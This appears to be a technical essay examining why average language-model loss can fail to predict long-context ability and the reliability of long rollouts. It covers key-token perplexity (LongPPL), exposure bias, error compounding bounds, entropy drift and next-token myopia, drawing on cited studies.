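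*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) found the same pattern in an LSTM, a type of network that Transformers have since replaced in most language models. Removing all context more than 150 to 250 tokens back at test time, depending on the dataset, raised perplexity by only 1%. Shuffling or reversing the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing them with random words raised it, so the network apparently used their general topic but not their order. Predicting frequent words required only the last 50 tokens, while predicting infrequent words required more than 200.

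LSTMs have trouble retaining information over long distances, so the result might have reflected the network more than the text. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, ran similar tests on the Routing Transformer, which could read 8,192 tokens and then had the best perplexity on PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. They scored 220,000 tokens near the ends of long passages. Overall perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of context. But for tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, about a tenth of the sample, perplexity kept falling up to 8,000. When they changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" in one novel, 2,300 tokens before the next heading, the loss on the "V" in that next heading rose by more than 10. An increase of 10 on one token raises the average loss over 8,000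 tokens by only about 0.001.

In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues compared the Routing Transformer with a simpler version that had only local attention. The Routing Transformer's perplexity was lower by about the same amount whether the models had a short context or a long one. Much of its advantage therefore came from modelling nearby text, even though its designers built it for long documents. So a model that ranks higher by loss may not be better at using long context.

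More recent models still need little context for most of their correct predictions. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters passages of up to 7,000 tokens from government reports, meeting transcripts and books. For each case in which the model's first choice was right by a clear margin, they hid the context and restored it from the end backwards until the model was right again. In 75 to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough. This design leaves out every token the model got wrong, including any it could have predicted from distant text but didn't. Vakilian and colleagues also compared the model's whole probability distribution with and without the distant text, and by this stricter standard distant text mattered noticeably more often.

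*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting. That count includes even tiny improvements, so it doesn't show that 40% of tokens depend on distant text in any way that matters. Other tokens became harder to predict, so the average could still have hardly changed.

A sequence can be predictable token by token and still make no sense as a whole. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four samplers that need no training and produce incoherent text by design. The samplers matched or beat trained models on generative perplexity, which is the perplexity that another language model assigns to the generated text. This measure is different from loss on human text.

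### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

One remedy for this problem is to average over fewer tokens. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins with LongEval, a test in which a model reads a long list of labelled lines and must report the number in one of them. The model answers in a full sentence, but most of it repeats the wording of the question, and only the tokens of the number depend on the list. In tests of two models at different prompt lengths, perplexity on those tokens correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence had almost no correlation with it.

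Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find them. A separate evaluator model scores every token twice, once with the full document before it and once with only the last 4,096 tokens or so. A token counts as a *key token* if it passes two tests:

- ln p(token | full context) − ln p(token | nearby context) > 2
- ln p(token | full context) > −2

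The first condition requires the distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times more probable. The second requires the token to have a probability of at least 0.135 given the full context, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with it. LongPPL is a model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues computed it for several models on government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rose linearly as perplexity fell.

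| Tokens in the average | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| All, with more weight on those that distant text helps | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The middle row is surprisingly weak for a measure that can count a token up to five times, and the rarity of key tokens probably explains much of this. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports a reproduction of LongPPL that found 3,920 key tokens in 49 documents of up to 32,768 tokens each. If all the documents had been that long, about one token in 400 would have been a key token. A weight of five would then raise the key tokens' share of the average from 0.25% to only about 1.2%.

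The contrast between the first and last rows may overstate the case against loss in general. The models came from different developers, and differences in tokenizer alone make ordinary perplexities hard to compare. A family of models with one tokenizer would be a fairer test of the average. The benchmarks also rely heavily on finding things in a long text, which is what loss on key tokens measures. On short texts, LongPPL can do worse than plain perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares ways of writing out a model's reasoning, and in that comparison LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while plain perplexity had 0.82.

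LongPPL can also leave out tokens that decide a task, because it scores only tokens whose prediction depends on distant context. For example, an agent that has just read an error message may need only the last 50 tokens to choose the command that determines whether its run succeeds.

### A proof that an error can vanish from the average

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that dilution can hide a failure completely. Their task is copying. The model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then has to write the same string again. It is a decoder-only Transformer (the standard design for language models) with position encodings that meet a technical condition called compactness, as most encodings in common use do. It always writes the bit it considers most likely. The proof goes as follows:

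1. Suppose the model can copy some endless string, α, at every length, always giving the right bit a probability above one half by a fixed margin.
2. Take the first n bits of α and flip one of them to make a new string, β. When n is large, the two strings differ in a tiny fraction of their positions. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues guarantees that such a Transformer gives almost the same output probabilities for two inputs that are close enough in this sense and end in the same symbol.
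3. The model therefore still prefers α's bit at every position, including the flipped one. When it should copy β, it writes α.
4. The flipped bit adds one large error to β's log-perplexity, the average loss per bit. Numerical safeguards keep that error finite, so its share of the average shrinks towards zero as n grows.

If the model copies α with complete certainty, its average loss on β tends to zero, even though it always copies β wrongly. Veličković and colleagues checked this on a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. They used a string of zeros for α and changed the final bit to 1 for β. As the strings got longer, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply while the log-perplexities of the two strings converged. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to stop early.

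They also show that the gradient of the average loss on β shrinks to zero as n grows, so training does hardly anything to correct the model's mistake. They argue that every prediction converges on its target, which can't be true at the flipped bit. The conclusion still holds, because that bit contributes a single bounded term, which goes to zero when divided by n. This division weakens the training signal just as it reduced the weight of the decisive tokens in the 10,000-token run.

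The proof's last step applies beyond copying and Transformers, because one bounded error among n tokens adds at most a constant divided by n to any average, including the average over an agent's trajectory. The other steps are more limited. They guarantee that a failing string exists at every sufficiently large length, but not that such strings are common or that anyone will need to copy one. They also assume that the model always outputs the likeliest bit. If it samples instead, the argument holds only if the number of bits times the chance of an error on each stays small. A model with a fixed error rate violates that condition on long enough strings, and then it can't reliably copy α either.

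So far the blame lies with averaging, but Veličković and colleagues find a problem in the loss on a single prediction too. Consider a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly with frequency a, always giving its chosen answer a probability of c. Its loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its preferred answer a probability of c = 0.7 has a loss of 0.53 nats. A more confident model that is right 85% of the time with c = 0.99 has a loss of 0.70 nats, because its loss on each mistake is 4.6 nats. Choosing by loss would select the less accurate model, which would also produce the right answer less often when sampled, 62% of the time compared with 84%. LongPPL reduces the dilution but doesn't fix this second problem.

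### When the average tracks the rare tokens anyway

A defender of loss can accept all of the above and still use loss to rank models. Suppose a developer trains a series of models on the same data with the same design, changing only their size. If the larger models are better at every kind of token, then the average will put the models in the right order even if the decisive tokens make up only a thousandth of it. Children's shoe sizes track their vocabularies in the same way, because both grow with age. (They stop doing so among adults.)

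The best evidence for this reply comes from a scaling law for key tokens. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained models at five sizes, from 31 to 821 million parameters (not counting embeddings), first on short sequences and then on long ones. From 109 combinations of size and training budget, they obtained

ln LongPPL = A/N^α + B/S^β + G/L^λ + C

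where N is the number of parameters and S and L are the numbers of training tokens in the short and long stages. This is the Chinchilla law with its data term split in two. When they fitted it to the smaller models, it predicted the larger ones they had held out with an average error below 2%. They then trained the largest model on about 100 billion tokens of long sequences. Its RULER scores generally rose along the way. Versions with more long-sequence training also tended to do better at web search and tool use after identical fine-tuning as agents, though the scores fluctuated.

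Loss on rare tokens can therefore fall about as smoothly as overall loss, which the reply requires. The support is indirect, because the law relates key-token loss to scale rather than to average loss. The constant C is also negative, so the formula would predict an impossible negative loss at large enough scales. Qiao and colleagues therefore treat it as a description of the range they tested. Even in a well-behaved family, researchers still have to measure how much loss on the tokens that matter falls for a given fall in the average.

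Models with different architectures can have similar average loss but differ on key tokens. Many recent models combine full attention, in which each token can draw on all earlier ones, with layers that need less compute, such as a sliding window over the most recent tokens. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a full-attention model and six such hybrids at several sizes. Their curves for ordinary validation loss almost coincided, but early in training the hybrids differed widely on key tokens, and the one with the largest window, 2,048 tokens, did worst. They suggest that a large window already contains enough to predict most next tokens, so the full-attention layers get little pressure to learn to retrieve information from further back. With more training, the designs reached similar levels on key tokens, so average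 loss is misleading mainly when comparing lightly trained models. Some of the contrast may also reflect the choice of texts, since validation loss was measured on web pages and the key tokens came from government reports.

**A change in the training data** can be worse, because it can improve one rare ability while weakening another. Fang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-2-7B for 200 steps on long texts, with the same ordinary loss and the same method of extending the context. The copy trained on books scored 24.0 on LongEval and 42.7 on RULER, while the copy trained on scientific papers scored 14.0 and 51.9. Since the two benchmarks rank these models in opposite orders, no single average could rank them correctly for both.

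A change in input length can also weaken the link between loss and ability. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* reports that perplexity can stay low, or even fall, as inputs grow to a million tokens, and argues that it may reflect only how well a model handles local information. Veličković and colleagues provide a cleaner test, in which a model has to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and test score across checkpoints was −0.94, so lower loss closely tracked better scores. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher loss tended to score better. The most accurate checkpoint on these longer strings had one of the worst losses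 because it was confident even when wrong, which loss penalizes heavily. This result comes from one small model on a task known to be hard for Transformers, but the Direct Approach relies on a similar extrapolation from short passages to long runs.

### Training on selected tokens

A developer who knows which tokens matter could also give them more weight in training. *Rho-1* (2024) proposed an early version of this, Selective Language Modeling, which selects the tokens best suited to a model's current stage of pretraining, and reported good results in mathematics and general text. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) points out that weighting tokens amounts to curating the training data. On this view, the ordinary loss already weights tokens, according to the text the developer collected.

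Fang and colleagues tested a loss for long contexts that weights each token by the ratio of its probability given the full context to its probability given only the nearby text, capped at five. After 200 steps of training on the same books, the LongEval score was 46 with the weighted loss and 24 with ordinary training, and the RULER score was 49.7 compared with 42.7. With scientific papers as the training data, LongEval improved only from 14 to 16. LongBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, rose by about one point in both cases. Because the data and the number of steps stayed the same, the gains are good evidence that weighting all tokens equally leaves some long-context ability undeveloped.

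*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) argues that a minority of high-entropy tokens drives effective reinforcement learning for reasoning. A token has high entropy when the model spreads its probability over several continuations, for example when it could either check its last step or go on to the next. High-entropy tokens are a sensible place to look for decisions, but looking only there would miss a confident mistake. In the copying proof, a model can be almost certain of the wrong value for the flipped bit, and its entropy there is then close to zero.

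Neither entropy nor dependence on distant text measures a token's effect on the outcome. To measure that directly, a researcher would need to change the token, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it still succeeded. Testing a 10,000-token run this way would take thousands of sets of reruns, and the results would hold only for that agent in that environment.

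## Exposure bias: predicting human text and continuing one's own

Weighting the tokens differently does not address exposure bias, the mismatch between the contexts a model sees in training and those it creates when it continues its own text. This mismatch may compound. One odd token could create an unfamiliar context in which the model predicts worse, making the next context odder still.

Suppose a model predicts human text perfectly except for one habit. At each token, it has a probability of 0.0005 of starting to repeat its last sentence, and once it has started, it never stops. People don't write like this, so the habit costs the model very little on human text:

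−ln(1 − 0.0005) = 0.0005 nats per token

If a model has a 0.05% chance at each token of entering a repetition loop it never leaves, the effect on its loss would be too small to notice. But the chance of writing 2,000 tokens without entering the loop is 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so 63% of 2,000-token rollouts end in a loop. Averaged over all rollouts, 736 of the 2,000 tokens are repetition.

Now suppose the model starts repeating itself just as often but always stops after 20 tokens. Repetition falls from 736 tokens per rollout to about 20, which could make a useless agent usable, but the loss on human text doesn't change. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, so the loss never measures what the model does once it has started repeating itself.

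### How fast errors can grow

Engineers who train robots and self-driving cars by behaviour cloning have the same problem. A car trained on recordings of a good driver sees few examples of driving at the edge of the road, so it has learned little about what to do once it drifts there. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) formalises the correspondence with language models. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, the human source is the expert, and appending the token produces the next state. If the loss at each step is the expected log-ratio between the expert's probabilities and the model's, then behaviour cloning and teacher forcing minimise the same quantity, up to a constant.

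They then borrow a bound that Ross and Bagnell derived for behaviour cloning in 2010. Let T be the number of steps and ε the learner's average error per step in contexts that the expert produced. The *regret* is the total extra cost when the learner acts alone, with each step costing at most 1. Then

Tε ≤ regret ≤ T²ε

The lower figure is what the errors cost if none of them has any aftermath. For the upper figure, suppose the learner has a probability of at most ε of making its first mistake at any given step, and everything after that mistake goes wrong. A mistake at the first step ruins T steps, a mistake at the second ruins T − 1, and so on:

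regret ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

The model that never leaves its loop comes close to this. Its rollouts contain an average of 0.1 repeated tokens at a length of 20 tokens and 9.7 at 200, so a rollout ten times as long has about ninety times as many repeated tokens. By 2,000 tokens the growth has slowed, because a rollout that is already looping can't start looping again.

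Errors grow this fast only if a slip takes the learner somewhere the expert's data never went, the learner stays lost there, and every lost step worsens the result. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that Ross and Bagnell showed this can happen in an environment with only three states. The harm from a slip also depends on its *recoverability*, μ, the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the loop, μ is tiny, since a person handed the page would write a new sentence. For a command that deletes the only copy of a database, μ is as large as the whole task. Agents have one advantage over prose writers, because the environment's replies, such as error messages, are text that the model did not write and may bring it back to familiar ground. But a small μ helps only a learner that has learned what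 the expert would do next, and the looping model has not learned this.

The T²ε bound requires the loss at each step to have an upper limit. Arora and colleagues use a log-ratio, which has no upper limit, so in their setting T²ε roughly describes how error grows with sequence length but doesn't guarantee a bound.

### Accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues looked for this growth in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, which is now mostly of historical interest. They took 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had the model continue them up to a length of 512 tokens. Computing the regret requires the human source's true next-token probabilities, which are unknown, so they used the probabilities from a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikitext-103 instead.

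They repeated the test with several decoding methods, which are rules for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable overall. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes those probabilities more even. Top-k and top-p sampling pick only from the most likely tokens. Excess error is the percentage by which the regret exceeded Tε.

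| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search (5 candidates) | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Top-k sampling (k = 100) | 35% | 17% |
| Top-p sampling (p = 0.94) | 49% | 22% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

Arora and colleagues describe accumulated error as growing near-quadratically. The curve does bend upwards, but the error is far below the worst case, T²ε. Greedy decoding produced about 1.6 times Tε, whereas T²ε over several hundred tokens would be several hundred times Tε. GPT-2's errors compounded, but most of them seem to have had a limited effect on later text.

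Every decoding method in the table used the same model with the same loss on human text, so the loss can't explain any of the large differences between the rows. Arora and colleagues conclude that the better text very probably comes from less accumulated error.

Some of the repetition has another explanation. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, which is what greedy decoding would produce. But that sequence has a probability of only 0.08%, while 13, 14 or 15 heads come up 53% of the time. So even without exposure bias, a perfect model decoded greedily might write duller and more repetitive text than people do. The excess-error column doesn't have this problem, because a perfect model would have no error in any context.

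The stand-in causes a problem specific to that column. After the same sentence has appeared five times, a fine-tuned GPT-2 probably also assigns a high probability to a sixth repetition. The two models' predictions would then be similar inside a loop, and the measured error would be too small where the text is worst.

Arora and colleagues also found that log-perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error in human contexts, but only 0.40 with the regret per token. The first correlation is high almost by definition, since both quantities are the average log loss up to a constant. The second was computed across different lengths of text from a single model. It shows that perplexity does not track how error builds up along a run, but leaves open whether a model with lower perplexity also has lower regret.

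### The case that models recover

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had earlier concluded that people overestimate exposure bias. They trained a Transformer on Wikipedia articles and let it continue from openings written either by people or by the model. If errors accumulate, the continuations of human openings should be better, and the gap should widen as the openings get longer. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the gap was around 1% or less, and it didn't widen noticeably as the openings grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Openings of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results.

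Human raters mostly agreed. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the continuations' quality 3.61 on average after human openings of 60 tokens and 3.59 after the model's own. The scores for how well the continuation fitted its opening were 3.93 and 3.80, and that gap didn't clearly grow with length either.

He and colleagues then deliberately damaged the openings. Shuffling the words of a human opening lowered the model's performance by 6 to 10% on one of the automatic measures. But when they let the model write for a while before scoring it, much of the drop disappeared. They call this *self-recovery* and suggest that it stops small errors from building up.

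They also ran a version with known true probabilities, using a large model in place of the human source and training a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's predictions were at most about 3% further from the source after its own openings than after the source's, compared with almost 90% further after shuffled openings. ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing, mostly predicted slightly better after its own openings. Its regret could therefore fall below Tε, so the lower bound is an assumption about how models behave.

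The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. He and colleagues mainly used plain sampling and openings of up to about 100 tokens, while Arora and colleagues found the most excess error with greedy decoding and beam search, on runs of up to 512 tokens. The looping model would come close to passing He and colleagues' test. Only 3% of its 60-token openings would contain a loop, so its average score could fall by 3% at most, yet 63% of its 2,000-token rollouts would fail. He and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their test. A model that ignored its context completely would pass, since a bad context couldn't make it any worse.

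After a shuffled opening about an air force officer, the model continued in fairly fluent English about squadrons and victories, so it had recovered its grammar and topic. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can find and undo a wrong assumption, which an agent would have to do if it made one at step 40.

*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) objects to the usual framing of exposure bias because, by the chain rule, a flexible enough model trained on true contexts could match the human distribution, and its rollouts would then match too. The paper instead describes exposure bias as a failure to generalise, judged by some measure other than likelihood that people usually leave unstated. Likelihood can't measure this failure because it doesn't reward a model for putting probability on a sensible new sentence instead of on gibberish if neither occurs in the test set.

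Schmidt seems right that the cause is a failure to generalise. The looping model, for example, has failed to learn that people don't loop. Such a failure can ruin a rollout as thoroughly as a bias in training can. But Schmidt's account does change what one should expect from more training, because enough data ought to remove the problem if the model can represent the human source.

### When length need not matter

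Foster and colleagues prove a version of this. In their setting, a learner receives n recorded runs of an expert and chooses from a set of candidate models, Π, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Older analyses bounded the error at each step and then multiplied by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues treat a whole run as one observation. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

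regret ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate models and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The length of the run, T, has disappeared.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. They produce the same run until their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whether one follows the learner or the expert. Switching from the expert's contexts to the learner's therefore adds nothing to the bound. If the total reward for a run is at most R, a run with a disagreement loses at most R, however many steps are left.

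This doesn't contradict the looping example, which holds the error per token fixed as the run gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how small the error becomes after training. The looping habit adds 0.0005 nats per token to the loss, or one nat per 2,000-token document. A training set of 100 such documents is therefore e¹⁰⁰ times more probable under an otherwise identical model without the habit. If Π contains that model, training will almost certainly favor it over the one that loops. Although the model has more chances to start looping in a longer document, training on longer documents also provides more evidence against the habit.

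This guarantee is of limited use to a forecaster because it depends on the number of runs and the size of Π, not on a measured loss. A forecaster with only a loss curve must still require a smaller error per token for longer tasks.

The conditions are also demanding. Most importantly, Π has to contain the expert. The model has to use the same parameters at every step, which Transformers do. The total reward has to stay bounded, as it does when a task ends in a single pass or fail. If every step earns its own reward, regret can grow with length again. For a partly random expert, like a human writer, regret falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much, though regret still doesn't depend on length if the total reward is bounded.

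Foster and colleagues' experiments meet this last condition because the imitator has the same network design as the expert it learns from. Regret did not rise significantly with run length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a task where a model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They explain that longer bracket sequences require a more complex expert, so the task itself becomes harder. This explanation is reasonable, but many long projects people want to give agents also become harder as they get longer.

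### When no model matches the writer

A language model of fixed size almost certainly can't represent everyone who has ever written. On the original Chinchilla law, a little over 0.08 nats per token of Chinchilla's excess loss comes from its limited number of parameters, and unlimited data would not remove it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this situation, known as *misspecification*. They compare the trained model with the best one in Π, using the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions over whole runs differ. With unlimited data, a good training method would guarantee

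distance(trained model, expert) ≤ C × distance(best model in Π, expert)

for some small constant C. For ordinary next-token prediction, C grows at least in proportion to the length of the run, and in the worst case no finite C will do. A good model may therefore exist in Π, and training may still choose a bad one.

Two hypothetical models show how that can happen. Model X matches human writing exactly except on one document in 10,000, where its excess loss is 10 nats per token. Model Y is the one that loops. Averaged over all documents, X is 0.001 nats per token above the floor and Y is 0.0005 above it. If these are the only models in Π, training selects Y, and more data makes that choice more certain. Yet 63% of Y's 2,000-token rollouts loop, while X's rollouts are practically indistinguishable from human text. The loss penalises a model much more heavily for failing to cover human text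 than for adding inhuman text.

Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better training objective would solve this. They prove that C must grow at least linearly with length for any method that adds up a separate loss for each token. The proof assumes that models don't share parameters across steps and that the best model's error is exponentially small. A method that compares the probabilities of whole sequences can keep C constant, but the optimisation it requires is impractical at scale. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep C close to constant for one simple family of models.

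So either outcome is possible in theory, depending on how well the model can represent its source. Real models are misspecified to some degree, and we have to measure how much that harms their rollouts.

### Entropy drift

One symptom can be measured without a stand-in for the human writer. If a model matched human text exactly, the average entropy of its predictions on its own text would equal its loss on human text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that the entropy was much higher. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but during long generations its uncertainty rose to the equivalent of 61.2 equally likely tokens, an increase of about 0.95 nats per token. Another Transformer had a higher perplexity on human text, 28.1, but rose only to 34.7 during generation. The two models' perplexities on human text were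 measured on different collections of text.

They also derived how large the gap could be for a given excess loss ε, text length T and vocabulary of M tokens:

gap ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

With ε = 0.0005, 2,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound allows a gap of about 15 nats. A uniformly random choice among 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 10.8 nats, so the bound does not exclude any possible gap.

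When generated text falls into a loop, each token becomes easier to predict, so entropy falls rather than rises. Text with too little entropy tends to read as repetitive, and text with too much as incoherent. Average entropy over many rollouts could look normal if half of them looped and the other half rambled.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each kind. Loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly at later positions, while entropy on the models' own text rose.

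Larger models did little better on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted power laws with an exponent of around −0.05, so a model ten times as large had only about 11% less drift. In the two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the exponent was about −0.13, so the same increase in size reduced drift by about 26%. On code it was about −0.3, which cut drift roughly in half. For prose at least, a forecaster could learn very little from the steady fall in loss with scale about how stable the rollouts were becoming.

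Cao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from rare words and ideas. In their simplified model, a rollout derails when it produces something that occurred only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such an item after m training examples is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). In prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. More data hardly helps because new rare items keep appearing. In their code dataset, α is 1.5, so the exponent is −1/3. These predictions are close to the measured values, but Cao and colleagues warn that three datasets aren't enough to establish the relationship.

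Instruction tuning may help explain why chatbots write long, coherent answers even though base models drift like this. Cao and colleagues find that it lowers entropy and raises the loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models now have too little entropy. A tuned model may therefore be steadier over a long answer than its base model despite having a higher loss on human text. In that case, choosing between them by loss would favor the base model, whose entropy drifts upwards. The newest models in this study date from 2024, and 1,024 tokens is a short run for an agent, so the study doesn't settle how current systems behave over hours of work.

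Discarding unlikely tokens, as top-p sampling does, involves a similar trade-off. It stabilises the text but raises the loss, because people sometimes use the discarded tokens. Cao and colleagues prove that a model's excess entropy could in principle be removed without increasing its loss, given a way to predict the entropy of future text, but their procedure is impractical. Ahmed and Singh propose a more practical method, which estimates how uncertain the model would be after each candidate token and adjusts that token's probability accordingly. They report better creative writing, summaries and mathematical reasoning than with the usual ways of discarding tokens.

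### Training on the model's own contexts

A more direct remedy is to include the model's own predictions in the training contexts. *Scheduled sampling*, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, randomly replaces some of the true tokens with the model's predictions but keeps the original text as the target. Suppose the text is "she put the kettle on the stove" and the model's prediction, "letter", replaces "kettle". The target is still "on the stove", so the model learns either to continue "she put the letter" with "on the stove" or to pay less attention to the previous word. Schmidt, citing Huszár, objects that scheduled sampling violates the underlying learning framework. It is statistically inconsistent, so the model may not converge to the distribution of human text even with unlimited data.

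DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, avoids this by changing the target along with the context. The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. Its regret grows in proportion to μT, so it grows only linearly with length if mistakes are easy to repair. Foster and colleagues show that when Π contains the expert and the model shares parameters across steps, no interactive method can improve on ordinary log-loss cloning for every set of models. Interaction can still help a great deal in particular cases, such as a two-step task they construct in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with only recordings has to master the first action, while DAgger can learn the correction instead. For language, the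 obstacle is the labor required, since a person would have to read the model's flawed drafts and repeatedly supply the next token.

*On-policy distillation* replaces the person with a stronger model, the teacher. The student model generates text, the teacher gives next-token probabilities at every position in it, and the student is trained to match them. Developers often measure the difference with the reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over the student's text and which ordinary loss doesn't capture. A student stuck in a 1,000-token loop can receive up to 1,000 corrections, where teacher forcing would have given none.

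The corrections are only as good as the teacher's predictions in those contexts. If the teacher also predicts that the loop will continue, it will train the student to continue it. The fine-tuned GPT-2 had this weakness when it stood in for a human. Rohatgi and colleagues also give distillation into a weaker student as an example of misspecification, since the student may be unable to represent what the teacher does. A teacher that scores tokens one at a time may give high scores to every step of a run that fails, whereas reinforcement learning can score the result.

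## Whether next-token training can teach planning

Exposure bias is a problem even for a model that has learned to predict human text well. A more basic worry is that next-token training may never teach a model to plan in the first place. Critics often call this kind of training *myopic*, but the word covers three different claims, which the post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates. Each claim denies the model a different kind of foresight:

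- *Lookahead* means working out something about later text because the next token depends on it. To predict a strong chess player's move, for example, it helps to consider the opponent's replies.
- *Preparation* means giving up some accuracy on the current token to compute something that will help with later ones.
- *Steering* means choosing a token for its effect on what comes afterwards. An agent steers when it runs a test now because the result will show what to fix.

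Next-token training can reward lookahead and preparation, but it gives a model no direct incentive to steer.

### How later errors train earlier computation

At every position in a text, a Transformer computes vectors called hidden states, and later positions read them through attention. The loss at a later position therefore depends partly on what the model computed earlier. Training adjusts the parameters by following the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and this gradient flows back through attention to the earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write it as a double sum:

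gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ is the parameters as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token, including by looking ahead when that prediction requires it. The terms with j > i train each position to compute information that helps predict later tokens. Since a model has limited capacity, it may learn to predict the current token slightly worse to predict later ones better.

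A model could steer text toward easier continuations only through the tokens it picks, but under teacher forcing those tokens never enter the text. Suppose that 60% of writers continue a passage with a subject that is easy to predict and 40% with a hard one. If a model raises the probability of the easy subject from 0.6 to 0.9, its average loss at that point rises from 0.67 to 0.98 nats, and the text that follows is no easier to predict.

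A model can still write text that steers what comes later, by imitating people who did so. If an engineer in the training data ran a test to learn from the result, a good predictor will tend to run it too. The post adds that the argument partly fails when the training text includes language model output, because the text then depends on what models predict.

### Evidence of foresight in trained models

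To find out how much preparation models learn, Wu and colleagues trained some Transformers normally and others without the j > i terms. They call the difference in loss the *myopia gap*.

The first experiment used an artificial task. The model reads a sequence of random numbers, and at each position it usually has to output the current number x. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it does better to compute each sine when the number arrives and store it. A two-layer Transformer learned to do this with ordinary training. Even at p = 0.01, when any given sine has a 90% chance of never being used, the model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. A model trained so that losses at later positions did not affect the computation at earlier ones had an error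 of 1.10.

On natural text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which leaves out the later terms. A version that could not read earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", meaning that features useful for predicting the current token also happen to help with later ones. To measure how much preparing for later text worsens GPT-2's prediction of the current token, they trained another model that read the ordinary model's hidden states for the earlier text, so its own computation could go entirely to predicting the current token. Its loss was only 0.02 nats lower.

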